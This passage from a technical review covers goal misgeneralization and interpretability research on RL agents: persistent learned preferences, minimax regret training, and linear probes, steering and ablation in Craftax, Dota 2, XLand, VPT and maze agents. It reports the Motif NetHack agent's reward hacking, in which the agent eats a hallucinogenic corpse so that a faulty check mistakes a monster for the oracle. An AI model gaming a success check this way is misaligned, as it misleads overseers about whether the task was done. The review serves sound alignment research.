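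Brown and Young found that agents trained on one goal and then another kept, on average, preferences from the first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to pursue crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither earned a reward in the second stage. Agents whose goals had included a greater variety of features also pursued a wider range of objects.

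When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and hindered it from learning the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A likely explanation is that the agent already went to red things, so it found red crosses and collected the reward, which left little for training to correct. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

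The order of the two goals could therefore change the result. When the goals shared a feature, the agent was often much less likely to value crosses if the cross came second. When they shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a method called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It uses a simulated learner with ten adjustable numbers in place of the real network, which has 4.8 million weights.

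1. A list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere.
2. The simulated learner has ten numbers, $w$. The value it gives an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The saliency matrix $S$ determines how quickly the learner comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another.
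3. Values determine choices. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the learner reaches it with probability $\Pi = \sigma(v)$. With objects $a$ and $b$, it reaches $a$ first with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulated training changes $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which increases

$$J = \Pi + \tau\,h(\Pi), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

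5. If there is a second goal, step 4 runs again for that goal, starting from the $w$ that the first stage left behind.
6. An outer loop compares the predicted choices with those of the real agents and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to bring them closer. These amount to 57 settings, which all 298 agents share.

The first term of $J$ rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so it stops the simulated learner from becoming perfectly reliable, which the real agents aren't either. The balance between the two terms shows up in the direction of each training step. Without a distractor, it is

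$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{T}\phi.$$

The step shrinks to zero when the goal's value $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so this target value is about 1.43, which corresponds to about an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Each stage of training therefore raises the current goal's value to the target and no further.

An example shows how persistence and blocking follow from this. Suppose the target is 1.4, all values start at zero, the features are equally salient, and training on one feature doesn't change the values of the others.

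| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

After the first stage, a red cross has a value of 0.7 because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 0.7, which it splits equally between red and cross. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its 0.7 because the second stage never updates it.

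The features aren't equally salient in the fitted model. Starting from zero, the fitted matrix gives the cross about 67% of the total value when the goal is a red cross, but the diamond only about 44% when the goal is a red diamond. This matches the exception among the real agents, the one trained on the red diamond, which preferred red.

The next table compares the method with simpler alternatives. Each figure is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between actual and predicted choices, so lower is better. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted the settings to agents with one training stage, then used them to predict the choices of agents with two stages.

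| Prediction method | All agents | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Only the last goal counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All goals count, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | not applicable |

The last row shows the best result that any set of scores could achieve, and latent policy gradients close almost four fifths of the gap between random guessing and that limit. The method did almost as well on agents left out of the fitting, with a divergence of 0.153. In 87.71% of pairs, it picked the object that the agent reached more often. This figure falls to 79.03% when the researchers first discard the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, presumably because doing so adds pairs where the agent rarely pursued either one.

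The comparison with the version that ignores order weakens the case for order effects. Order clearly affects some agents, but across all of them, knowing it barely improves the predictions. Taking the earlier goal into account at all matters much more.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, which is a concern because the 140 versions of VPT differed so much after nearly identical training. The averages over many agents are more reliable than the individual cases, such as the agent trained on the red diamond. The study also used one network design and one training algorithm, and the model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

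### Average reward and worst-case regret

Designers can also influence the learned goal by including situations in which the intended goal and a likely substitute require different actions, as the 2% of CoinRun levels did. How much this helps depends on how much weight training gives these situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call the substitute a proxy goal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the intended one.

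Suppose a mouse is trained on 1,000 maze levels, with cheese in the top-left corner in 999 of them and somewhere else in one. It earns a reward of 1 for finding the cheese. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which is 1 for a policy that always goes to the cheese and only 0.001 lower for one that always goes to the corner. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, either policy may result. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the levels where the agent is later used, the corner-seeking policy will average only 0.1.

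Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly and fails in the new situations. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Which policy the agent learns depends on the kinds of tendencies that Brown and Young measured.

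The proposed remedy replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best return that any policy could get there and the return that $\pi$ gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is smallest. The corner-seeking policy in the example has a regret of 0 in 999 levels and 1 in the remaining one, so its worst-case regret is 1, compared with 0 for the cheese-seeking policy. A policy within 0.01 of this optimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, including the rare one, so it has to go to the cheese there too. Its average regret will therefore be at most 0.01 on any mixture of the levels it meets later.

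Comparing the agent's return with the best possible return is essential, because training that concentrated on the level with the lowest return might settle on one where walls completely enclose the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so the agent would learn nothing. Regret in that level is also zero, so a search for high regret moves on to levels where the agent could have done better.

The training program stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them more often. If distinguishing levels came to make up half of the training levels, an agent that headed for the corner would lose 0.5 on average instead of 0.001.

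Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before ordinary training, which draws levels at random, produced the intended goal.

| Grid-world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
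| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The example's share of 1 in 1,000 is below the threshold in every row. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with a share of 1%, and some succeeded with less. The most robust method combined ACCEL, a program that also creates edited copies of high-regret levels, with an exact calculation of regret. It succeeded in all three grid-worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

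However, calculating regret exactly requires an algorithm that can solve each maze, and few games have one. The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by luck. The program then underestimates the best possible return and fails to select the levels the agent most needs.

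The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare. When there were none, the agent learned the intended goal only if the program's edits could create some. The approach also assumes that designers can train on these levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct on them.

### A hallucinated goal in NetHack

The second of these assumptions failed in NetHack, an open-ended dungeon game. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the task's reward combined with one based on the judgments of a language model, Llama 2. The model read pairs of short messages from the game and judged which was more promising. The researchers then trained a separate network to turn these judgments into a reward for each message. For example, agents earned a large reward for the message "The door opens" and none for kicking the kitten.

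The task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon, and success earned a reward of 50. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, which looked like a breakthrough on a task that nobody had made real progress on without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, appears.
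2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Approach another monster without attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Wait until the hallucination makes the monster look like the oracle. The program that checks for success looks only at how nearby characters appear, so it declares the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward alone leads to acceptable behavior but the combination doesn't. The paper supports this claim, with the qualification that the agent trained on the task reward alone failed to discover the trick because it lacked skill. It made no meaningful progress on the task either. Agents trained on the language model's reward alone played cautiously and stayed alive longer, but had no reason to look for an oracle. The combination gave one agent both the skill to survive and a reason to exploit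 the faulty check. The language model's reward may also have helped the agent find the trick more directly, since the messages the model rated highly include announcements of kills and offers to eat a corpse.

The agent earned the full task reward in training by doing what the faulty check counted as success, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. Regret-based training wouldn't have helped, since an agent that exploits the check has no regret to reduce. It did help to change the check so that success while hallucinating didn't count. With that change, the agent still found the oracle, though less often.

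Rewording the prompt also changed the agent's goal. Klissarov and colleagues gave the language model a prompt with nearly the same meaning that, among other changes, asked it to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained with the resulting reward went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The two prompts made no significant difference on the ordinary task of maximizing the game's score. As with VPT and the villagers, agents that perform equally well on a familiar measure can behave very differently in other situations.

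### From mazes to richer games

The specific results of these experiments are unlikely to carry over to Minecraft, since they differed even between simple games. Randomizing 2% of the levels was enough in CoinRun, but Cheese in the Corner needed 10%, and the preference for shape over color reversed from one maze to another.

The general principle should carry over better. Reward determines which goal an agent learns only to the extent that training separates that goal from the alternatives. A richer game has many more alternatives, and nobody can list them in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew the proxy goal in each grid-world, so they could recognize a level that distinguished it from the intended goal. Before anyone tested VPT on villagers under leaves, researchers had little reason to think of that situation.

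Regret-based training is especially difficult in games with long chains of prerequisites. A program can't calculate the best possible return in a Minecraft world the way it can solve a small maze, so it has to estimate it from what agents have already achieved. That approach failed even in Keys and Chests, which has only one prerequisite. In Minecraft, an agent has to get a dozen or so steps right before anyone learns that a given world allows a diamond pickaxe.

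Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist is relevant to VPT, which was trained to imitate people before it received any reward. But VPT is a poor test of the finding because the drift penalty preserved some of its earlier behavior by design.

Craftax would allow a better test. Researchers could reward an agent first for one achievement and then for another, using pairs that share prerequisites and pairs that don't, and see which achievement it pursues when both are available. The game runs fast enough that training 298 agents for a billion steps each would take about 300 hours on one graphics card. This could show whether an agent that first learned to collect wood for its own sake still collects more wood than it needs after being rewarded for collecting iron, as the agents with the keys did with keys.

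## Searching the network for a representation of the goal

Tests of behavior can narrow down what an agent pursues, but they can't show whether the network stores a target that someone could overwrite. To find out, researchers have to look at the activations, often with linear probes. These probes can predict an agent's next move very accurately, but much of what an agent will do next is obvious from the state of the game, so their accuracy is weaker evidence of a stored goal than it seems.

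### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Craftax agent represents the item it will craft next. The procedure has four steps.

1. The researcher lets the trained agent play many episodes and records its activations $h_t$ at every step.
2. The researcher labels each step in hindsight. If the agent crafts something at step 300 and its next product is a stone pickaxe at step 480, all the steps in between get the label "stone pickaxe".
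3. A linear classifier learns to predict the label from the activations. It gives item $k$ the probability

$$p(k \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h_t + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h_t + b_j}},$$

   and training adjusts the vectors $w_k$ and the numbers $b_k$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
4. The researcher measures the classifier's accuracy on new episodes. Testing it on other steps from the same episodes would flatter it, because neighboring steps are almost identical.

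Adding $w_k$ to the activations raises the probe's score for item $k$, so $w_k$ can also be used as a steering vector. If the network uses that direction to store its target, adding $w_k$ should change what the agent does.

The network computes its activations from the current observation and what it retains from earlier ones, so they can't contain more information about the agent's next move than the full history of observations does. But unlike the current observation, the activations may retain information about something no longer in view, or they may combine scattered facts into a form that a linear classifier can use. To detect either difference, the researcher trains a second probe, called the observation baseline, on the raw observation and compares it with the probe trained on the activations.

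### When the inventory gives the answer away

In the symbolic version of Craftax, the agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives its length as 8,268. The 99 squares in view take up 8,217 of these numbers, at 83 per square, and the inventory takes up 16. The rest cover details such as potions, armor, health and the direction the agent is facing.

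Suppose an agent always makes a wooden pickaxe next when it has no pickaxe, and a stone one next when it has a wooden pickaxe. Let $x$ be 1 if the inventory contains a wooden pickaxe and 0 otherwise. A probe on the raw observation can predict the next item from $x$ alone. With a logit of $10x - 5$ for "stone pickaxe" relative to "wooden pickaxe", it gives the correct item a probability of 99.3% in both cases.

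A probe on the activations will predict the next crafting goal just as well, since the network needs information about the pickaxe to choose its actions. But the probe may only be decoding a copy of the inventory. A researcher who trained only that probe might see its near-perfect accuracy and report that the agent represents its next crafting goal.

Now suppose that an agent with a wooden pickaxe makes a stone pickaxe half the time and a stone sword the other half, depending on whether it met a zombie a few moments ago. The zombie is out of view, so the observation doesn't settle the matter. In 1,000 recorded steps, half of them without a pickaxe, the predictors would score as follows:

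| Predictor | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common item | 500 |
| Probe on the observation | 750 |
| Probe on the activations, if they carry no trace of the choice | 750 |
| Probe on the activations, if they carry a clear trace | 1,000 |

Only the difference between 750 and 1,000 would be evidence that the network adds something. The probe may still have found a memory of the zombie rather than a plan to make a sword. The researcher would have to change the activations to tell which.

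### Predicting a team's next target in Dota 2

Two well-known studies of game-playing agents reported striking results from probes without this baseline. One studied OpenAI Five, a system of five networks that play Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 40 minutes and offers many intermediate targets. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main paper on the system, says it is hard to tell whether an agent attacking a tower planned to do so or is just doing the most damage it can in the next few seconds.

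Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small neural networks to predict upcoming events from the agents' hidden state, the running memory that each agent carries from one step to the next. The events included destroying an enemy building, losing one of the team's own and reaching a place on the map. These decoders are nonlinear, so they can find patterns that a linear probe would miss. Their training labels count down to the event:

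$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 when the event occurs and $\gamma$ is $1 - 1/900$. At about 7.5 steps a second, the label is about 0.6 if a tower will fall in one minute and 0.08 if it will fall in five. Training handled the game in slices of 34 seconds, so for events beyond the end of a slice the decoder's own prediction at the boundary stood in for the true label.

The decoders often identified targets well in advance. In one game against the reigning world champions, they predicted an attack on the enemy's middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the other, they predicted an attack on a tower beside the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy came to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

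The only comparison was between versions of the agent from different points in training. Decoders made longer-range predictions from the later versions, but this could happen without any stored plan. A better team plays more consistently, so someone who saw only the players' positions might also find its attacks easier to predict. A decoder trained on the raw observations would have tested this.

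The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and these predictions kept improving for longer than those about the team's own targets. The agent doesn't try to lose buildings, so the predictions of enemy attacks presumably draw on knowledge in the hidden state of where the game is heading. The predictions of the team's own attacks may draw on the same knowledge rather than on a goal. Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the hidden state to see whether the team would attack something else.

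### Agents that receive their goal as an input

The other study, DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), trains agents in XLand, a large collection of three-dimensional worlds and tasks. Each agent receives a description of its goal, such as putting a black pyramid on an orange floor. A goal may offer several options, any of which earns the reward. Since the researchers already knew the goal, they wanted to find out what the network represents about the agent's progress towards it.

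The researchers recorded 30,000 episodes and clustered the activations with a Kohonen network, which places similar activation patterns next to one another on a two-dimensional map. For each property of interest, such as "the agent is holding an object", they labelled every cluster by how often the property was true in it. They counted a property as represented if these labels reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false ones. If the agent is in a rewarding state 5% of the time, always answering "no" gives 95% ordinary accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

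This guards against lucky guessing, but the analysis compares the network's modules only with one another, not with an observation baseline built from the raw images. The screen presumably shows whether the agent is holding something, so finding that information in the activations is unsurprising.

The finding that the activations distinguished rewarding states from others is harder to dismiss, because the agent never receives the reward as an input. It has to work out from the image and the goal description whether the two match. A baseline would still have helped, because the agent's behavior may reveal whether it is being rewarded. In one puzzle, it shuffled cubes for most of a minute and stopped once they were in a rewarding arrangement. Standing still next to objects may therefore be a fairly good sign that the agent is receiving reward.

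The clusters also indicated whether the agent had correctly judged the relations relevant to the option it was pursuing, but not whether it had correctly judged every relation in the goal. The researchers take this to mean that the agent attends mainly to its chosen option. That would be a sign of a selected target inside the network, but part of the difference could be because judging every relation correctly is harder.

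XLand agents have an internal estimate of the value of each option because the designers built the network to compute them separately. In one episode, an agent was carrying the pyramid to the orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead. An agent trained without these built-in estimates might or might not develop anything similar.

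### A Craftax agent with no sign of a stored goal

In *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent*, Thomas Bush looked for stored goals in an agent trained on Craftax, using an observation baseline. He wanted to run a small-scale test of Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. He did the work in the seventh cohort of MATS, a research training program in AI alignment, and describes it as preliminary.

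Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps, using PPO and the ordinary Craftax rewards. The transformer, a design called GTrXL, can draw on a buffer of past observations and was the best performer known in the game. The agent received symbolic observations. Bush chose Craftax because he thought its prerequisites and shared skills might encourage a general mechanism for pursuing goals.

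He trained linear probes to predict four things:

- the next achievement that would earn the agent a reward
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square in view that it would interact with

The probes were highly accurate, but so were the baseline probes on the raw observation. According to Bush, this is because the view and the inventory often make it clear what the agent should do next. When he then used the probes' vectors as steering vectors, they did not cause the agent to pursue other goals.

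Bush concludes that the agent does not reason by linearly representing these four goals, and the results support this fairly well. Bush also concludes that the agent's activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, so that it doesn't appear to represent explicit goals at all. Four linear probes can't establish this stronger conclusion.

The transformer can remember things that have gone out of view and combine facts nonlinearly, which a linear probe on the current observation can't do. The activations still gave no advantage, which suggests that the agent's next move rarely depends on anything that isn't apparent from the current observation. However, the probe on the observation probably had the advantage of many more inputs, because a network with 5 million weights can connect 8,268 inputs to at most about 600 units in an ordinary first layer.

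### Why a tie leaves a stored goal possible

The network of the agent with fixed crafting habits might store its target in an explicit slot, which holds "stone pickaxe" whenever a wooden pickaxe is in the inventory, or it might contain only reflexes triggered by the inventory. In both cases, the probe on the activations ties with the baseline, because the inventory determines the answer. A tie therefore provides no evidence of a goal but does not rule one out.

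The steering test is therefore more informative, because changing the contents of the slot should redirect the first agent. But adding the probe's vector may not change the slot. In the recorded games, the slot's contents always correspond to the network's copy of the inventory, so a probe that reads only the copy is as accurate as one that reads the slot. Adding that probe's vector would make the network represent a wooden pickaxe that the agent doesn't have, and could leave the slot unchanged. The agent might then try to mine stone with its bare hands.

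Bush reports the steering result in one sentence and doesn't specify which layers he changed or how strongly. A vector that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong can disrupt the agent's play altogether. The failure is evidence against the network storing a simple goal that is easy to overwrite. It would be stronger evidence if the same method had worked on something the network certainly represents, such as the agent's health.

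A more revealing test would use only steps where the observation leaves the next goal open. Most steps in an ordinary game are easy to predict, and including them can hide a real difference between the two probes on the few that aren't. Researchers could compare the probes only on steps where the baseline probe is unsure. They could also build worlds with coal on one side of the agent and iron on the other, and check whether the activations indicate its destination before its path does.

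### Nonlinear codes, distant targets and other training

A network can store information in a form that no linear probe will find. For example, it might encode a target in two numbers that have the same sign for wood and opposite signs for stone. A linear probe can't separate these cases because it relies on a weighted sum of the two numbers.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports some evidence that another kind of agent, a language model that navigates a grid, encodes its surroundings nonlinearly. Linear probes identified the contents of the grid's cells with only 39.1% accuracy and did worse than small neural networks trained on the same activations. These nonlinear probes recovered a rough map that usually marked the goal's true cell but also several cells around it.

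Nonlinear probes need a baseline even more than linear ones, because a powerful enough probe can compute the agent's next move even if the network has not. If Bush had used a nonlinear probe on the activations, he would have needed an equally powerful one on the observation for comparison.

His four targets also all concern what happens next. When an agent gathers wood for a diamond pickaxe, its next item is wood, but its larger aim is the diamond. A probe also can't find a goal that never changes. If an agent always tries to collect as many achievements as possible, every recorded step has the same label, so a classifier has nothing to learn. Such a goal may exist only in the weights, as a fixed tendency to prefer some actions to others. Bush did have more success redirecting the agent by changing its weights.

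Goals that depend on memory would be easier to study with probes, because the current observation doesn't reveal them. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) modified Craftax to make a suitable game called ForageWorld. The agent sees only a 9-by-11-square area of a 96-by-96-square world. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half. Cows, the source of food, become scarce where the agent has eaten, so it has to leave and come back later.

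After exploring, the trained agents returned directly to places where they had found food, and they preferred places where they had eaten less often. A network without memory did much worse. When an agent sets off for food beyond the edge of its view, its current observation doesn't include the destination, so the network plausibly stores it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from the 512 numbers in its memory. They trained each decoder on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the last quarter. Their baseline was the agent's average displacement, which shows whether the decoder beats a guess based on how far the agent usually travels, but not how much the decoder could have learned from the current view. In some experiments, they also trained the agent to report its position, so a map in its memory would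 partly reflect that extra training.

How an agent learns may also matter. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained to predict recorded behavior in a grid-world, where each recording shows an agent pursuing a sequence of subgoals. The subgoals aren't labeled in the recordings, but linear probes could recover them from activations deep in the network. With longer training, the subgoals became harder to recover close to the output.

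A network trained to predict someone else's behavior predicts better if it infers their goal, since the same view could precede a turn towards any of several targets. An agent trained by reward produces its own behavior, and each situation can simply trigger its next action. If this difference explains the contrast with Bush's result, VPT before reinforcement learning would be better to probe than the Craftax agent, because it learned to predict human players with many different intentions.

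### How a small agent finds trees

A network that doesn't store its agent's goal still has to produce behavior that looks goal-directed. EleutherAI, a research group, examined the internals of a small agent that does this in Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft. The group trained the agent with PPO to break wood, and made the task easier by keeping the digging button always pressed and limiting the agent's movements. The agent also earned rewards for jumping, having a tree in view and being close to one.

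The network takes small grayscale images as input and has three convolutional layers, which scan for local patterns. EleutherAI first generated artificial images that would make the agent turn left or right. These suggested that it turns towards rough textures, which trees have. Tests on real screenshots supported this idea, as the agent tended to turn towards a tree on either side, and its preference reversed when the researchers mirrored the image. It still turned towards trees at night, when they look brighter than their surroundings, so it wasn't simply comparing light and dark.

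The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible. In each of the second and third layers, they found a unit that was fairly consistently active when trees were present. They calculated that a small change in the third-layer unit would strongly affect the agent's turning in the expected direction. They could not make sense of many other units and gave up on a full explanation.

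As far as EleutherAI could tell, the network detects trees, turns the agent towards them and keeps it moving forward. This resembles the bundle of reflexes in the wood-gathering example more than a stored target, although a network that only ever pursues trees doesn't need a place to store other targets. The agent can still look clever, for example when it leaves the bottom log of a tree in place so that it can climb up and reach more wood. EleutherAI points out that someone who didn't know the game or the training objective would find it very hard to predict what such a mechanism would lead to.

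### A long task with a short memory

The VPT agent takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds, but its memory covers only 6.4 seconds, so it can't simply remember which steps it has completed. Jucys and colleagues compare the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia who could still play long piano pieces.

VPT may be able to infer much of its current goal from the screen. A row of carried items is always visible at the bottom, and an agent that sees a stone pickaxe there but no iron one can tell that it needs iron. This would make the goal easy to read from the observation, as in Craftax. The agent also seems to use its memory of earlier frames, since Jucys and colleagues found that it copes well when they move items to other slots, including slots that are visible only when the inventory is open.

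They looked at this memory through the network's attention heads. Each head compares a query $q$, computed from the current frame, with a key $k_i$ for each frame in memory. It then takes a weighted average of the information $v_i$ from those frames:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

VPT has 64 attention heads, 16 in each of four layers. At every moment, some attend to the last three or four frames. Others keep attending to particular frames from further back, such as the one in which a block of dirt broke or a notice appeared that the agent had made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames show what the agent is doing and the older ones help it recognize its place in the task. They call this speculative, and attention weights alone can't confirm it, because a head may attend to a frame without affecting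 what the agent does.

When the researchers reset VPT's memory at every step, so that the agent had only the current frame to act on, it barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. This shows that VPT depends on its memory, but the memory needn't contain a goal. An agent also needs memory to track how long it has been hitting a block and which menu item it has just clicked.

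A temporary loss of memory did less harm. Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 frames in the middle of an episode with solid red, which in effect wiped the memory, and then restored the normal view. The probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. The agent was looking at a tree, so it may have needed no memory to resume. A better test would wipe the memory when the screen doesn't show what to do next.

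### What ablation can miss

If one small part of VPT's network held the current goal, disabling it should have a large effect. Jucys and colleagues tested this on a recorded 15-second episode at the villager-tree. For each of the 300 frames, they set the 8,192 numbers that the attention heads produce to zero, one at a time. This made a meaningful difference only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, and almost none when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

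This pattern may be due more to the arithmetic of probabilities than to the network. Suppose an ablation halves the odds of attacking. A probability of 50% falls to 33%, but a probability of 99.99% falls only to 99.98%. Jucys and colleagues rejected this explanation because they saw nearly the same pattern when they measured changes in the logarithm of the probability. However, the logarithm corrects the problem only for low probabilities. Halving the odds changes it by 0.69 at 0.01%, by 0.41 at 50% and by just 0.0001 at 99.99%. The one difference they report between the two measures is that the logarithm shows some effects when the probability of attacking is near 0%, as this explanation predicts. Measuring the change in the odds would show whether the explanation is right.

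Ablating a whole head is a bigger intervention. Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023), in *Mining the Diamond Miner*, replaced the output of each head in VPT with its average and found one in the first layer, head 0.9, that strongly affects the network's preference for attacking. Removing it didn't markedly change the agent's performance. Evidently the rest of the network compensates, or the agent attacks with so much confidence that losing some has little effect. In the later study, the most influential single numbers in the first layer also belonged to this head. VPT uses the attack action on trees, stone and ore alike, so even a complete account of head 0.9 wouldn't reveal what the agent is trying to get.

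Head 3.3, in the last layer, is a more interesting candidate. Jucys and colleagues noticed a distinctive pattern in its output whenever the agent needs the crafting table's menu. The pattern begins as soon as the previous subtask is finished, lasts while the agent selects the table, jumps, places the table under itself and opens it, and then stops. It recurs at several points in an episode. This is roughly how a stored subgoal should behave, because the signal persists through a series of different actions and ends when they succeed.

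The pattern might also be a by-product of the routine, or a response to something on the screen that the researchers overlooked. A probe on the raw frames could test whether the screen already shows the need for a table when the pattern begins. Researchers could also copy the pattern into the network while the agent is chopping a tree with a table in its inventory. If the agent stopped chopping to place the table and open its menu, the pattern would help direct its behavior.

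## Redirecting an agent by editing its activations

The clearest cases of retargeting by editing activations come from agents trained in simple maze games. These agents see the whole maze at once, and it contains only one or a few objects to pursue. This makes a target much easier to find in their networks than in those of agents trained on Minecraft or Craftax. Researchers have steered one maze agent to a new location by changing a single activation, but it is debatable whether this changes the agent's goal or only its representation of where an object is.

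### A mouse with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the 15 cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agents differed in how far from the top-right corner the cheese could be during training. For this agent, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. The agent, drawn as a mouse, starts at the bottom left. Its network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and its input is a small image of the maze. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

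When the cheese is outside its usual region, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In a few mazes it reaches neither. Unlike "go right" in CoinRun, "go to the corner" would not have earned the full reward in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there, so it had to learn something about cheese as well as the corner.

Mini and colleagues tested whether they could predict the agent's choice in about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A simple statistical model was 82.4% accurate using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both along the maze's paths and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to go for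 the cheese when these distances were short. In one maze it made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation determines which one prevails. They also argue that straight-line distance has its own influence, although only the number of steps affects the reward. This second claim is weaker because the two distances from the fork are strongly correlated, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. In four of the 13 agents they compared, straight-line distance had no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction.

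### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer arranges its activations in grids called channels, each a coarse map of the image. About halfway through this network, one layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. The team first described its search through these channels in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023). Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. By moving the cheese and watching the channels, the team found ten more that followed it.

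A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the agent's behavior, so Mini and colleagues tested the eleven channels by swapping in activations from other mazes:

1. They ran the network on maze B and recorded the activations in the eleven channels.
2. They ran it on maze A, which had different walls, but replaced the activations in those channels with the ones from maze B.
3. They let the rest of the network compute the agent's action as usual.

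If the channels convey only the location of the cheese, the swap should make the agent act as if the cheese were where it is in maze B, and should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most probable action at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese locations differed and 11% of the time when they matched. The channels therefore affect behavior largely through the location of the cheese, but they also convey something else.

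The team also measured how much the swaps changed the agent's action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

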